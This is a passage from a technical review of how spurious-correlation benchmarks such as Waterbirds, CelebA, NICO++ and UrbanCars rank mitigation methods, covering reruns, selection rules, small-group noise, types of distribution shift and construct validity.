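Bell and colleagues trained the methods again with the SubpopBench library, with attribute labels available throughout and selection on validation data. Their study shares eight benchmarks with the original:

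| Benchmark | Original winner | Winner in the rerun | Rerun winner's original deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | DFR, 91.0 | LISA, 87.0 | 2.3 |
| CelebA | DFR, 90.4 | DFR, 87.8 | 0 |
| MetaShift | MMD, 85.9 | ReSample, 80.0 | 0.3 |
| NICO++ | CRT, 43.3 | Focal, 37.8 | 6.6 |
| CheXpert | ReWeightCRT, 76.0 | CBLoss, 75.1 | 1.3 |
| CivilComments | LISA, 73.7 | GroupDRO, 72.5 | 3.1 |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO, 76.0 | GroupDRO, 75.6 | 0 |
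| ImageNetBG | Mixup, 82.4 | CRT, 78.2 | 2.2 |

The last column shows how many points the rerun's winner trailed by in the original tables. The winner changed on six of the eight benchmarks, or on five of seven without ImageNetBG, which has no attribute labels. Bell and colleagues tested a few more methods than the original tables list, but all of their winners appear in those tables, so the extra methods do not explain the changes.

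Most of the changes are small. Anyone who had picked ReSample from the original tables would have been only 0.3 points behind on MetaShift. Focal is an exception, as it was tied for 15th of 19 on NICO++.

The selection rule is unlikely to explain the change on Waterbirds. DFR scored 91.0% there originally and at most 87.0% in the rerun, since that was the top score, from LISA. This drop of at least 4 points is much larger than the selection rule's effect on the eight methods above and the 0.3-point variation between DFR runs that Yang and colleagues report. One possible explanation is the new random search over hyperparameters. DFR may also be more sensitive to selection than methods that do not train on the validation data.

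### Selecting without labels

If nobody has labeled the attribute even in the validation data, worst-group accuracy is not available for selection. Yang and colleagues tested several substitutes. They took the record of each model's validation scores during training, used each rule to choose a stopping point, and compared the result with the best stopping point according to the test data. The average losses in worst-group accuracy, in points, were:

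| Rule for stopping | Six datasets | CheXpert | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Highest mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

Across all 12 datasets, selecting models by worst-class accuracy loses 2.4 points, and selecting them by overall accuracy loses 10.2. The loss from using overall accuracy is largest where one class is rare. About 90% of the CheXpert scans belong to a single class, so a model can raise its overall accuracy while doing worse on the other class. The choice of selection rule makes little difference on MetaShift, where the classes are nearly equal in size. Yang and colleagues cite a similar finding from Idrissi and colleagues, a drop of more than 20% when models are selected by average validation accuracy.

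They infer that labels for the validation data may be unnecessary, since removing them lowers scores by less than 2 points on average across methods. But on CelebA, removing them lowers DFR from 86.3% to 73.7%, BSoftmax from 83.3% to 69.6% and GroupDRO from 78.5% to 68.3%, and ReSample overtakes DFR as the best method.

### Which groups count

Worst-class accuracy is worst-group accuracy with a coarser list of groups, and the pneumonia X-rays from two hospitals show what a coarser list can miss. One hospital supplied 90% of the patients with pneumonia, and the other supplied 90% of the healthy ones. Consider a classifier that recognizes only the hospital, next to GroupDRO trained without attribute labels and so with the two classes as its groups:

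| Measure | Hospital-only classifier | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90 | 90.2 |
| Mean accuracy of the two classes | 90 | 90.4 |
| Mean accuracy of the four groups | 50 | 50.2 |
| Accuracy on the worst group | 0 | 0.0 |

GroupDRO's scores almost exactly match those of a model that detects only the hospital. GroupDRO is about 90% accurate on each class, so per-class accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy would favor it over a model that had learned something about pneumonia but got 80% of each class right.

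The choice of groups can also change the ranking of methods, even when the scoring measure stays the same. On Waterbirds, ReWeight beats CRT by 86.9% to 79.7% when both balance over all four groups, but CRT leads by 76.3% to 72.5% when they balance over the two classes. The second pair of scores comes from selection on validation data, but that rule made almost no difference on Waterbirds for methods that ignore attributes, so most of ReWeight's 14-point fall must come from the groups it trained on.

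However, finer groups are not always better. A group's accuracy is the weighted average of its parts' accuracies, so splitting it can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged. CheXpert scores would look better if the groups distinguished only patients' gender, and worse if age were added to the existing groups. Each split also leaves fewer images for measuring each part's accuracy.

### The noise in a small group

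If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set contains $n$ independent images from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a group's true accuracy is 40%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 15.5 points with 10 images and 6.9 points with 50. On Waterbirds, where the rarer groups have roughly 650 test images each, the standard error is about 1.5 points at an accuracy of 80%.

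NICO++ should have 50 test images for each of its 360 combinations, but its 17,483 images average 48.6 per combination, so some have fewer. The scores suggest that the worst group is often one of these. Without labels, CRT scores 33.3% and ReWeight scores 25.0%, both with no variation over three runs. Neither score is possible with 50 images, because each correct answer would add 2 percentage points.

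CBLoss's result with labels, 37.8 ± 1.8, fits one run at 33.3% and two at 40.0%. CRT's winning 43.3 ± 2.7 fits two runs at 40% and one at 50%. In both cases, the figure after the ± matches the standard error of the mean, although Yang and colleagues call it a standard deviation. For three runs, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3}$ times as large, so the spread between runs on NICO++ with full labels would reach 4.7 points, not 2.7. Most of the differences between methods fall within that spread.

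The rerun by Bell and colleagues shows the same pattern. On NICO++, Focal won with 37.78%, followed by ReSample with 35.56% and GroupDRO with 33.33%. Each score is the average of three runs. Two of Focal's runs, one of ReSample's and none of GroupDRO's reached 40.0%, and the rest stayed at 33.3%. In a group of 15 images, one more correct answer raises accuracy from 33.3% to 40.0%, so Focal's win may depend on a few images.

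All methods are tested on the same images, so some of this error cancels when they are compared on one benchmark. Not all of it cancels, because two methods can have different worst groups. The cancellation also does not help predict whether the ranking would hold for new images or on another benchmark.

Taking the minimum adds a bias. If $\hat{A}_g$ is the measured accuracy on group $g$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat{A}_g\right] \le \min_g \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}_g\right]$$

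because the minimum picks out whichever group had bad luck. Imagine a model that is exactly 84% accurate on every one of 360 groups, each with 50 test images. Its true worst-group accuracy is 84%, but its measured worst-group accuracy would average 67%. Ten groups with 10 images each would be enough to produce an average minimum of 65%. A low score on NICO++ is therefore partly a product of how many groups there are and how small they are.

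This helps distinguish the two methods that did worst there with full labels. DFR has the lowest average accuracy of all 19 methods, so its failure is real. ReWeightCRT has the lowest worst-group accuracy, at 23.3%, but its average accuracy of 85.0% is the fourth highest, so its low rank may come from a few images in a single small group.

### False alarms and thresholds

Even a precise worst-group score does not measure false alarms. Yang and colleagues call the tradeoff between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision fundamental.

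On CheXpert, ReWeightCRT raises worst-group accuracy from ERM's 50.2% to 76.0%, but worst-class precision falls from 37.6% to 29.8%. The published averages give rough counts for every 1,000 scans, of which about 100 belong to the rarer class. ERM finds about 55 of those 100 and wrongly assigns about 86 other scans to that class, while ReWeightCRT finds about 77 and wrongly assigns about 174. Which model is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure.

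The tradeoff is not universal, though. Across the 19 methods with full labels, the correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision is −0.58 on CelebA but +0.79 on Waterbirds. DFR illustrates the difference:

| | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DFR | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 62.6 | 90.4 | 69.1 | 91.0 |
| Worst-class precision | 76.4 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 77.5 |
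| Average accuracy | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 92.3 |
| AUROC | 98.4 | 97.9 | 91.0 | 97.4 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's scores separate the two classes, regardless of the decision threshold. DFR raises AUROC considerably on Waterbirds, where all the other measures also improve, but leaves it about the same on CelebA. On CelebA, the model labels more people blond after DFR, so it finds more of the blond men but also mislabels more people who are not blond. A gain of more than 20 points in worst-group accuracy can therefore come from separating the classes better, or mainly from predicting the rare class more often.

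## Controlled datasets: how the type of shift decides which method works

Noise and tuning explain part of the disagreement between benchmarks. The datasets could explain another part, because training data can differ from test data in several ways, and a method that corrects one difference may not correct another. Yang and colleagues define four such differences by splitting a classifier's prediction into three factors.

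They treat an image $x$ as a combination of core features, such as the shape of a bird, and the attribute $a$. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of label $y$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence the core features give for the label, which Yang and colleagues assume is the same in training and test data. The second is how much more common the attribute is among images with this label than among all images, comparing only images with the same core features. The third is the frequency of the label.

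A Waterbirds photo might have water in the background but be too blurry to show what kind of bird it is. The core features then carry no information, so the first factor is 1. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, and a water background is 3.7 times as common among them as in the whole training set. The second factor is therefore 3.7, and the probability of a waterbird is 0.23 × 3.7, or 85%. In the test set, the background is unrelated to the label, so the second factor is 1 and the water should not change the prediction.

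The four types of shift affect the second or third factor:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute is much more common with one label than in general in the training data, but not in the test data.
- Attribute imbalance: one attribute is much rarer than another in the training data, but not in the test data.
- Class imbalance: one label is much rarer than another in the training data, but not in the test data.
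- Attribute generalization: some attributes never appear in the training data but do appear in the test data.

A dataset can contain several types at once. Yang and colleagues classify their 12 datasets as follows:

| Dataset | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| CelebA | Yes | | Yes | |
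| MetaShift | Yes | | | |
| X-rays from two hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| CheXpert | | Yes | Yes | |
| CivilComments | | Yes | Yes | |
| NICO++ | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MultiNLI | | Yes | | |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays from Boston) | | Yes | | |
| Clinical notes | | | Yes | |
| ImageNetBG | | | | Yes |
| Living17 | | | | Yes |

Of the eight benchmarks that Bell and colleagues reran, only Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift contain a spurious correlation by this classification. The other five may still be useful, but they mainly pose a different problem.

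Some of the classifications are debatable. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes MultiNLI as having a strong spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues measured a normalized mutual information of only 0.04 between its labels and negation words, but this measure is low for any rare cue, and only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word. Even if all of those pairs were contradictions, the measure would reach just 0.12, about the same as CelebA's 0.11.

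### Retraining the features or the classifier

To find out which part of a network each shift damages, Yang and colleagues separated the layers that produce features from the last layer, the classifier. They trained each part in the usual way, with balanced sampling, or with balanced weights. Compared with ERM, worst-group accuracy changed by the following number of points, averaged over the datasets with the same dominant shift:

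| Part with balanced training | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

CRT and DFR retrain only the last layer, so they should do well under the first two shifts and gain nothing under the others. A new last layer can reduce the weight on the background, but it cannot add features the network never learned for a rare attribute. If an attribute is missing from the training data, there are no examples of it to balance.

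The gain on datasets with spurious correlations could come from correcting class imbalance. Yang and colleagues report results without attribute labels unless they state otherwise, and without those labels "balanced" means balanced by class. Class balancing does little about the correlation itself, but three of the four datasets with a spurious correlation also have imbalanced classes.

We can check this against the published scores. The next table gives the gains of CRT and DFR over ERM when no attribute labels are available. Class evenness is the normalized entropy of the labels, which is 1 when all classes are equally common.

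| Benchmark | Spurious correlation | Class evenness | CRT's gain | DFR's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | No | 0.47 | +32.9 | +34.1 |
| CelebA | Yes | 0.61 | +12.0 | +16.1 |
| CivilComments | No | 0.67 | +4.6 | +1.2 |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 0.78 | +7.2 | +19.9 |
| NICO++ | No | 0.98 | −1.7 | +3.0 |
| MultiNLI | No | 0.99 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| MetaShift | Yes | 0.99 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| ImageNetBG | No | 1.00 | +1.4 | −2.4 |

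CRT beats ERM by more than 4 points on all four benchmarks with uneven classes and stays within 2 points of it on the other four. MetaShift, the only benchmark with a spurious correlation and even classes, is in the second group. ERM already scores 82.1% on MetaShift, which leaves less room for improvement, so this one result is not conclusive. But across the eight benchmarks, class imbalance predicts CRT's gains better than the presence of a spurious correlation does.

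DFR follows the same pattern except on Waterbirds, where it gains almost three times as much as CRT. Its advantage there probably comes from training on the evenly split validation images, and so depends on how the dataset's creators divided them.

### Why training picks up a cue it does not need

When the shape of a bird determines the label, the second factor in the three-factor formula equals 1, because the label adds nothing to what the shape already implies about the background. An ideal classifier would therefore ignore the background in a clear photo, yet networks trained by ERM often use it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using tasks that a linear classifier could solve perfectly from the core features. They found two separate causes, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

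The geometric skew concerns the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that still classify every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. On real images, a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples, perhaps because larger samples contain harder cases. Using core features to fit only the small minority of examples in which the cue is misleading therefore takes much smaller weights than using them to fit the whole training set. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the majority and core features for the minority.

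If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, and $r = \|w_{\min}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the cue satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

With $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the cue moves an example by at least 1.2. That is enough to push an example at the minimum distance of 1 across the boundary. With $r = 0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11, so the cue hardly matters.

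The statistical skew comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start of training, all examples have a similar loss, so the average update increases the weight on any cue that usually agrees with the label. Later updates could undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. If the cue agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the training examples, its influence relative to the core features after time $t$ is at most of the order of

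$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

Halving this bound takes the square of the training time, for example one million steps instead of one thousand.

To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the cue was right for half of the examples and wrong for the rest. They then copied the examples where the cue was right until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Copies do not change where the examples lie, so they create no geometric skew. Neural networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the cue than those trained on the original, with both handwritten digits and small photographs.

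The same reasoning suggests that giving rare examples more weight can correct the statistical skew but not the geometric one, because it has much the same effect as copying them. Discarding examples from the majority reduces both skews but leaves less training data. Different methods could therefore work best on two benchmarks with the same 95% correlation if one benchmark is larger or harder to fit.

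The gap between methods' scores also depends on the size of the dataset. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares methods on Colored MNIST at two training set sizes, with the same type of shift. IRM beats ERM by 3 points with 500 images (72.0% against 69.0%) but by only 1 point with 2,000 (91.0% against 90.0%).

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler classification with two types of shift. Diversity shift, in which training and test data contain different features, resembles attribute generalization. Correlation shift, in which training and test data contain the same features but these go with different labels, resembles spurious correlation. Recent work such as *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction.

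Let $z$ be the features that do not determine the label, with distribution $p$ in the training data and $q$ in the test data. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ those that occur in both. The sizes of the two shifts are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\, dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\, dz$$

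Suppose half the digits in a dataset are red and half are green, and color agrees with the label for 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Both colors occur in both sets, so the diversity shift is 0, and the correlation shift is 0.8. If all the test digits were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift would be 0.

For real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples and estimate both quantities from its features. Most of the datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift. They then compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift (Colored MNIST, a version of CelebA, and NICO, the predecessor of NICO++). A method gained a point for each dataset on which it scored above ERM's error bar and lost a point for each on which it scored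 below. Here are the five methods that finished ahead of ERM on either kind:

| Method | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC (suppresses the strongest features during training) | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet (reduces reliance on image style) | +1 | −2 |
| VREx (penalizes unequal losses across environments) | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

No method finished ahead on both kinds of shift. Across all 16 methods, including ERM, the correlation between the two columns is −0.08, so success on one kind did not predict success on the other.

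The individual points are weaker evidence. ERM's error bar on one of the diversity datasets was 0.0, so MMD earned a point for scoring 81.7% against ERM's 81.5%. VREx and GroupDRO lead under correlation shift only because of Colored MNIST, where they scored 56.3% and 32.5% against ERM's 29.9%. On CelebA and NICO, they were within ERM's error bar. IRM had the highest score on Colored MNIST, 60.2%, but fell below ERM on CelebA. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that noise makes it unclear whether results follow a pattern across datasets with the same kind of shift.

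Real data can also combine the two. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) uses simulated data in which a reliable feature agrees with the label at a constant rate of 80%. In the hardest setting, a spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in the training environments but 20% and 0.1% of the time in the test environments, and the noise in the features increases more than tenfold. The versions of the method being compared differed most in this setting.

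### Datasets built to order

Researchers who build a dataset can change one property and hold the others fixed, so they know what caused any change in the results. But they also choose how strong the correlation is, so their datasets don't show how often such correlations occur in practice. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates datasets built this way from ordinary ones in which researchers later discovered a spurious correlation, such as collections of skin cancer images from different devices and hospitals. Only the ordinary datasets give evidence of what happens when researchers don't intervene, and even then, researchers tend to report the cases where they found a problem.

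Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. The collection comes in two versions, each with an easy, a medium and a hard setting:

- In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of the pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures share a single background across breeds. In the test data, the breeds appear on different backgrounds, mostly ones that belonged to another breed.
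- In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds. In the hard setting, for example, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and snow, while labradors and corgis appear in mountains and deserts. The test data swap the backgrounds of the two pairs.

All breeds are equally common, so class balancing has no effect. In the many-to-many version, the combinations of breed and background that appear in the training data are also equally common, and none contradicts the correlation. This means there is no rare group to give more weight to, which some methods rely on.

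The results below are test accuracies. The first two columns use a ResNet-18. MMD-AAE is a version of MMD with an additional network that reconstructs the features.

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard | Average of six settings, ResNet-18 | Average of six settings, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7 | 47.0 | 63.1 | 70.2 |
| GroupDRO | 60.9 | 52.8 | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| IRM | 63.8 | 44.5 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
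| CORAL | 72.2 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 77.5 |
| MMD-AAE | 72.6 | 58.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 |

In the comparison by Lynch and colleagues, CORAL and MMD-AAE, which make the features from different environments more alike, beat ERM by 8 to 9 points with the smaller network. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, CORAL did not clearly beat ERM on any of the three datasets dominated by correlation shift. Both studies test reversed or altered correlations, so the type of shift alone does not decide which method wins. To select models, Lynch and colleagues used data from the training environments, while Ye and colleagues used test data for two of their three datasets.

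MMD-AAE also drops from the best average to ERM's level when the larger network replaces the smaller one. The difficulty levels depend on the network too. Lynch and colleagues set them by how well ERM performed, without a theoretical reason for the differences. With the ResNet-50, ERM scores higher on the hard many-to-many setting (58.7%) than on the medium one (53.1%). Not every setting isolates one kind of shift, either. In the medium one-to-one setting, the test pictures of corgis show snow, a background absent from the training data.

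*Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SpuCo, a software package that includes both adjustable and more realistic datasets. In the adjustable dataset, which has digits on colored backgrounds, users can set the number of classes, the amount of label noise, and how easy the background is to learn. SpuCoAnimals has real ImageNet photographs in four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs) and eight groups.

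*Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports results on SpuCoAnimals that differ greatly from those on Waterbirds. ERM has an average accuracy of 80.3% but a worst-group accuracy of only 8.3%. Group balancing raises worst-group accuracy by about 33 points, to 41.1%, but lowers average accuracy by about 30 points, to 49.9%. GroupDRO gives a similar result. A benchmark that reported only worst-group accuracy would not show this drop in average accuracy.

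The revised version of the SpuCo paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), adds SpuCoSun, a dataset with four classes and 16 groups. It has two variants, one with a spurious feature that networks learn early in training and one with a feature they learn later. The later feature is harder for methods that infer the groups. This makes sense for JTT, because its first network's mistakes do not identify the examples that contradict the spurious feature if the network has not yet learned that feature. More groups made the task harder for every method, and more classes made it harder to improve worst-group accuracy without losing average accuracy.

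### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds contains one deliberate shortcut, but real images often contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study two together. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and the object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

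ERM is 97.6% accurate on data like the training data. Its accuracy is 15.3 points lower when only the background is misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object is, and 69.2 points lower when both are. Li and colleagues then gave several methods labels for one shortcut or for both. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost:

| Method | Labels | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
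|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Both, for tuning | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| GroupDRO | Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DFR | Background only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | Object only | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

When only one shortcut is labeled, GroupDRO makes the model rely less on that shortcut and more on the other. DFR does the same to a lesser degree. Discarding images until the groups are equal in size illustrates why. Balancing the backgrounds this way leaves only 10% of the training images, and in these the object still matches the car 95% of the time, so the object still helps the model classify the car, while the background no longer does.

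On images with a misleading background and a matching object, GroupDRO with background labels is 91.8% accurate, compared with 83.2% for ERM. On images with a matching background and a misleading object, its accuracy is 69.1%, compared with 86.5% for ERM. A benchmark with labels only for the background would not detect the second result, so GroupDRO would look successful. SubpopBench considers a single attribute per dataset, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation.

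Methods that infer the groups had the same problem, and which shortcut they suppressed depended on a seemingly minor tuning detail, how long the initial model was trained. After one epoch, an ERM model's predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Accordingly, JTT with one initial epoch lost 8.1 points when the background was misleading and 13.3 when the object was, while JTT with two lost 23.3 and 5.3.

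Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in ImageNet, where many training photos of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, so this shortcut has a large effect. They have less convincing evidence that suppressing other shortcuts makes this one worse. Training against texture shortcuts increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images.

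### Induced shifts in hospital records and text

Another way to control a shift is to add it to real data. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with seven other methods, including GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL, at predicting deaths in intensive care. They trained on data from three US regions and tested on data from a fourth.

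To each patient's record they added a false clue, which was the true outcome, reversed with a certain probability. In the test region, they reversed it 90% of the time. In the training regions, they varied the average rate from 10%, which makes the clue very helpful in training, to 50%, which makes it useless. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Average reversal rate in training | ERM, selected on training regions | Best other method | ERM, selected on a separate region | Best other method |
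|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

With the strongest correlation, ERM does worse than chance in the test region. The best alternative improves on it by about 0.1 but remains far below the 0.879 that ERM reaches without the false clue. With a useless clue, the methods perform about the same. The comparison somewhat overstates the alternatives' advantage, because the table shows only the best of seven, chosen after the fact.

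The rule for selecting models mattered more than the choice of method. In the separate region, Zhang and colleagues reversed the clue half the time, so a model that relied on it did badly there. Selecting models on this region raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678, a gain nearly four times as large as the best method's advantage under the original rule. A hospital would need data from a suitable second site to do the same.

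On real chest X-rays with no added shift, no method consistently beat ERM. CORAL scored higher than ERM on pneumonia (0.756 against 0.718) but lower on eight diagnoses together (0.855 against 0.862). In another test, Zhang and colleagues selected patients so that men had the higher death rate in the training regions and women in the test region. Again, no method consistently beat ERM. Colored MNIST reverses the correlation almost completely, so it is closer to the extreme case in the table than to these X-rays.

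The same induced shift can favor opposite choices on different datasets. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a software library for testing models that pick up on the source of a text. It used the same sampling settings to create a spurious correlation in several text datasets, then compared ERM with backdoor adjustment, a method designed for this kind of shift. Backdoor adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 28% to 39% on one hospital dataset but lowered it from 83% to 52% on another, and from 51% to 38% on CivilComments. The study tested backdoor adjustment only with default settings, so tuning might reduce the losses.

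Keeping the spurious feature is sometimes better than dropping it. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates predictions with and without such a feature, under pairs of shifts that look the same in the data available to the model. In each pair, one shift affects the spurious feature and the other affects a different variable. Dropping the feature gives smaller errors when the feature shifts a lot, and keeping it gives smaller errors when the other variable shifts. A practitioner could not tell from the available data alone which shift had occurred, and would need to know something about how the data arose.

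## Three proposed tests of a valid benchmark

When two benchmarks rank mitigation methods differently, one may be faulty, or both may be sound but measure different things. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and addressed it with the concept of construct validity, which is the extent to which a test's scores measure what people take them to measure.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this idea to machine learning. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as income, and the inference rests on assumptions that may be wrong. For example, an artist with great wealth and a low income has a higher status than the income suggests. COMPAS, a system that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts any new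 arrest within two years as reoffending. This measure therefore includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest.

The construct that spurious-correlation benchmarks are meant to measure is a method's ability to stop models from relying on a spurious correlation. The benchmarks measure it indirectly, through worst-group accuracy on a particular dataset. But methods don't always raise worst-group accuracy by reducing reliance on the spurious attribute. On CheXpert, for example, CRT gains 32.9 points over ERM when it balances only the classes.

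Jacobs and Wallach separate validity from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. One model for rating teachers gave a New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Spurious-correlation benchmarks have a similar problem. Most winners changed when Bell and colleagues reran SubpopBench, and Delzer and Bender blame some erratic scores in their own study on validation sets with only two examples of each minority group.

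Jacobs and Wallach say that validity is always a matter of degree, and they list several kinds of evidence for judging it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their list to language models that grade other models' answers. The two most relevant kinds here are convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same construct that have already been validated. It lacks discriminant validity if it also picks up constructs it was not meant to measure.

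Both ideas come from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). One of its examples is a study in which schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, while the children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The scores depended far more on the measuring procedure than on the trait. Campbell and Fiske concluded that agreement is evidence of validity only if it comes from independent procedures, and that agreement between two nearly identical procedures is evidence of reliability.

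### The three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose that a spurious-correlation benchmark should meet three requirements, and they give a statistic for each:

1. ERM failure: ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. They train a model by ERM, measure its accuracy on each group, and take the standard deviation over the groups.
2. Discriminative power: the benchmark should give different methods different scores. They take the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies.
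3. Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones. This needs a measure of similarity, for which they introduce a statistic called $K$.

To compute the third statistic for benchmark $i$, they correlate the methods' scores on it with the scores on every other benchmark $j$. They then fit a line to these correlations:

$$r_{ij} \approx \alpha_i - \beta_i \, |K_i - K_j|$$

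The slope $\beta_i$ is the benchmark's convergent validity. Waterbirds has a slope of 0.41, so its expected correlation with another benchmark falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$. A slope near zero means that similarity in $K$ does not help predict agreement. The requirement also covers disagreement with dissimilar benchmarks, so it includes part of what Campbell and Fiske call discriminant validity.

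### How K works

Bell and colleagues argue that a spurious correlation makes a task harder to the extent that three conditions hold: the attribute and the label often go together, the model can easily learn the attribute, and it has difficulty learning the label itself. $K$ is meant to reflect all three. It compares two versions of the same network on the worst group in the test set:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

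$X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the worst group's inputs and true labels. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained by ERM, which lets it use the spurious correlation. $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with ReWeight, which penalizes reliance on the spurious attribute. The network is a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a standard language model, for text.

The likelihood of a whole group is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the true labels, so its logarithm is a sum. Dividing by the number of examples $n$ gives

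$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{\text{RW}}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{\text{ERM}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which is the ERM model's average loss on the group minus the reweighted model's. Bell and colleagues do not state that they divide by $n$, but their values make little sense otherwise. A total of 1.32 over the roughly 640 test images of waterbirds on land would mean that the two models' probabilities differ by only 0.2% per image.

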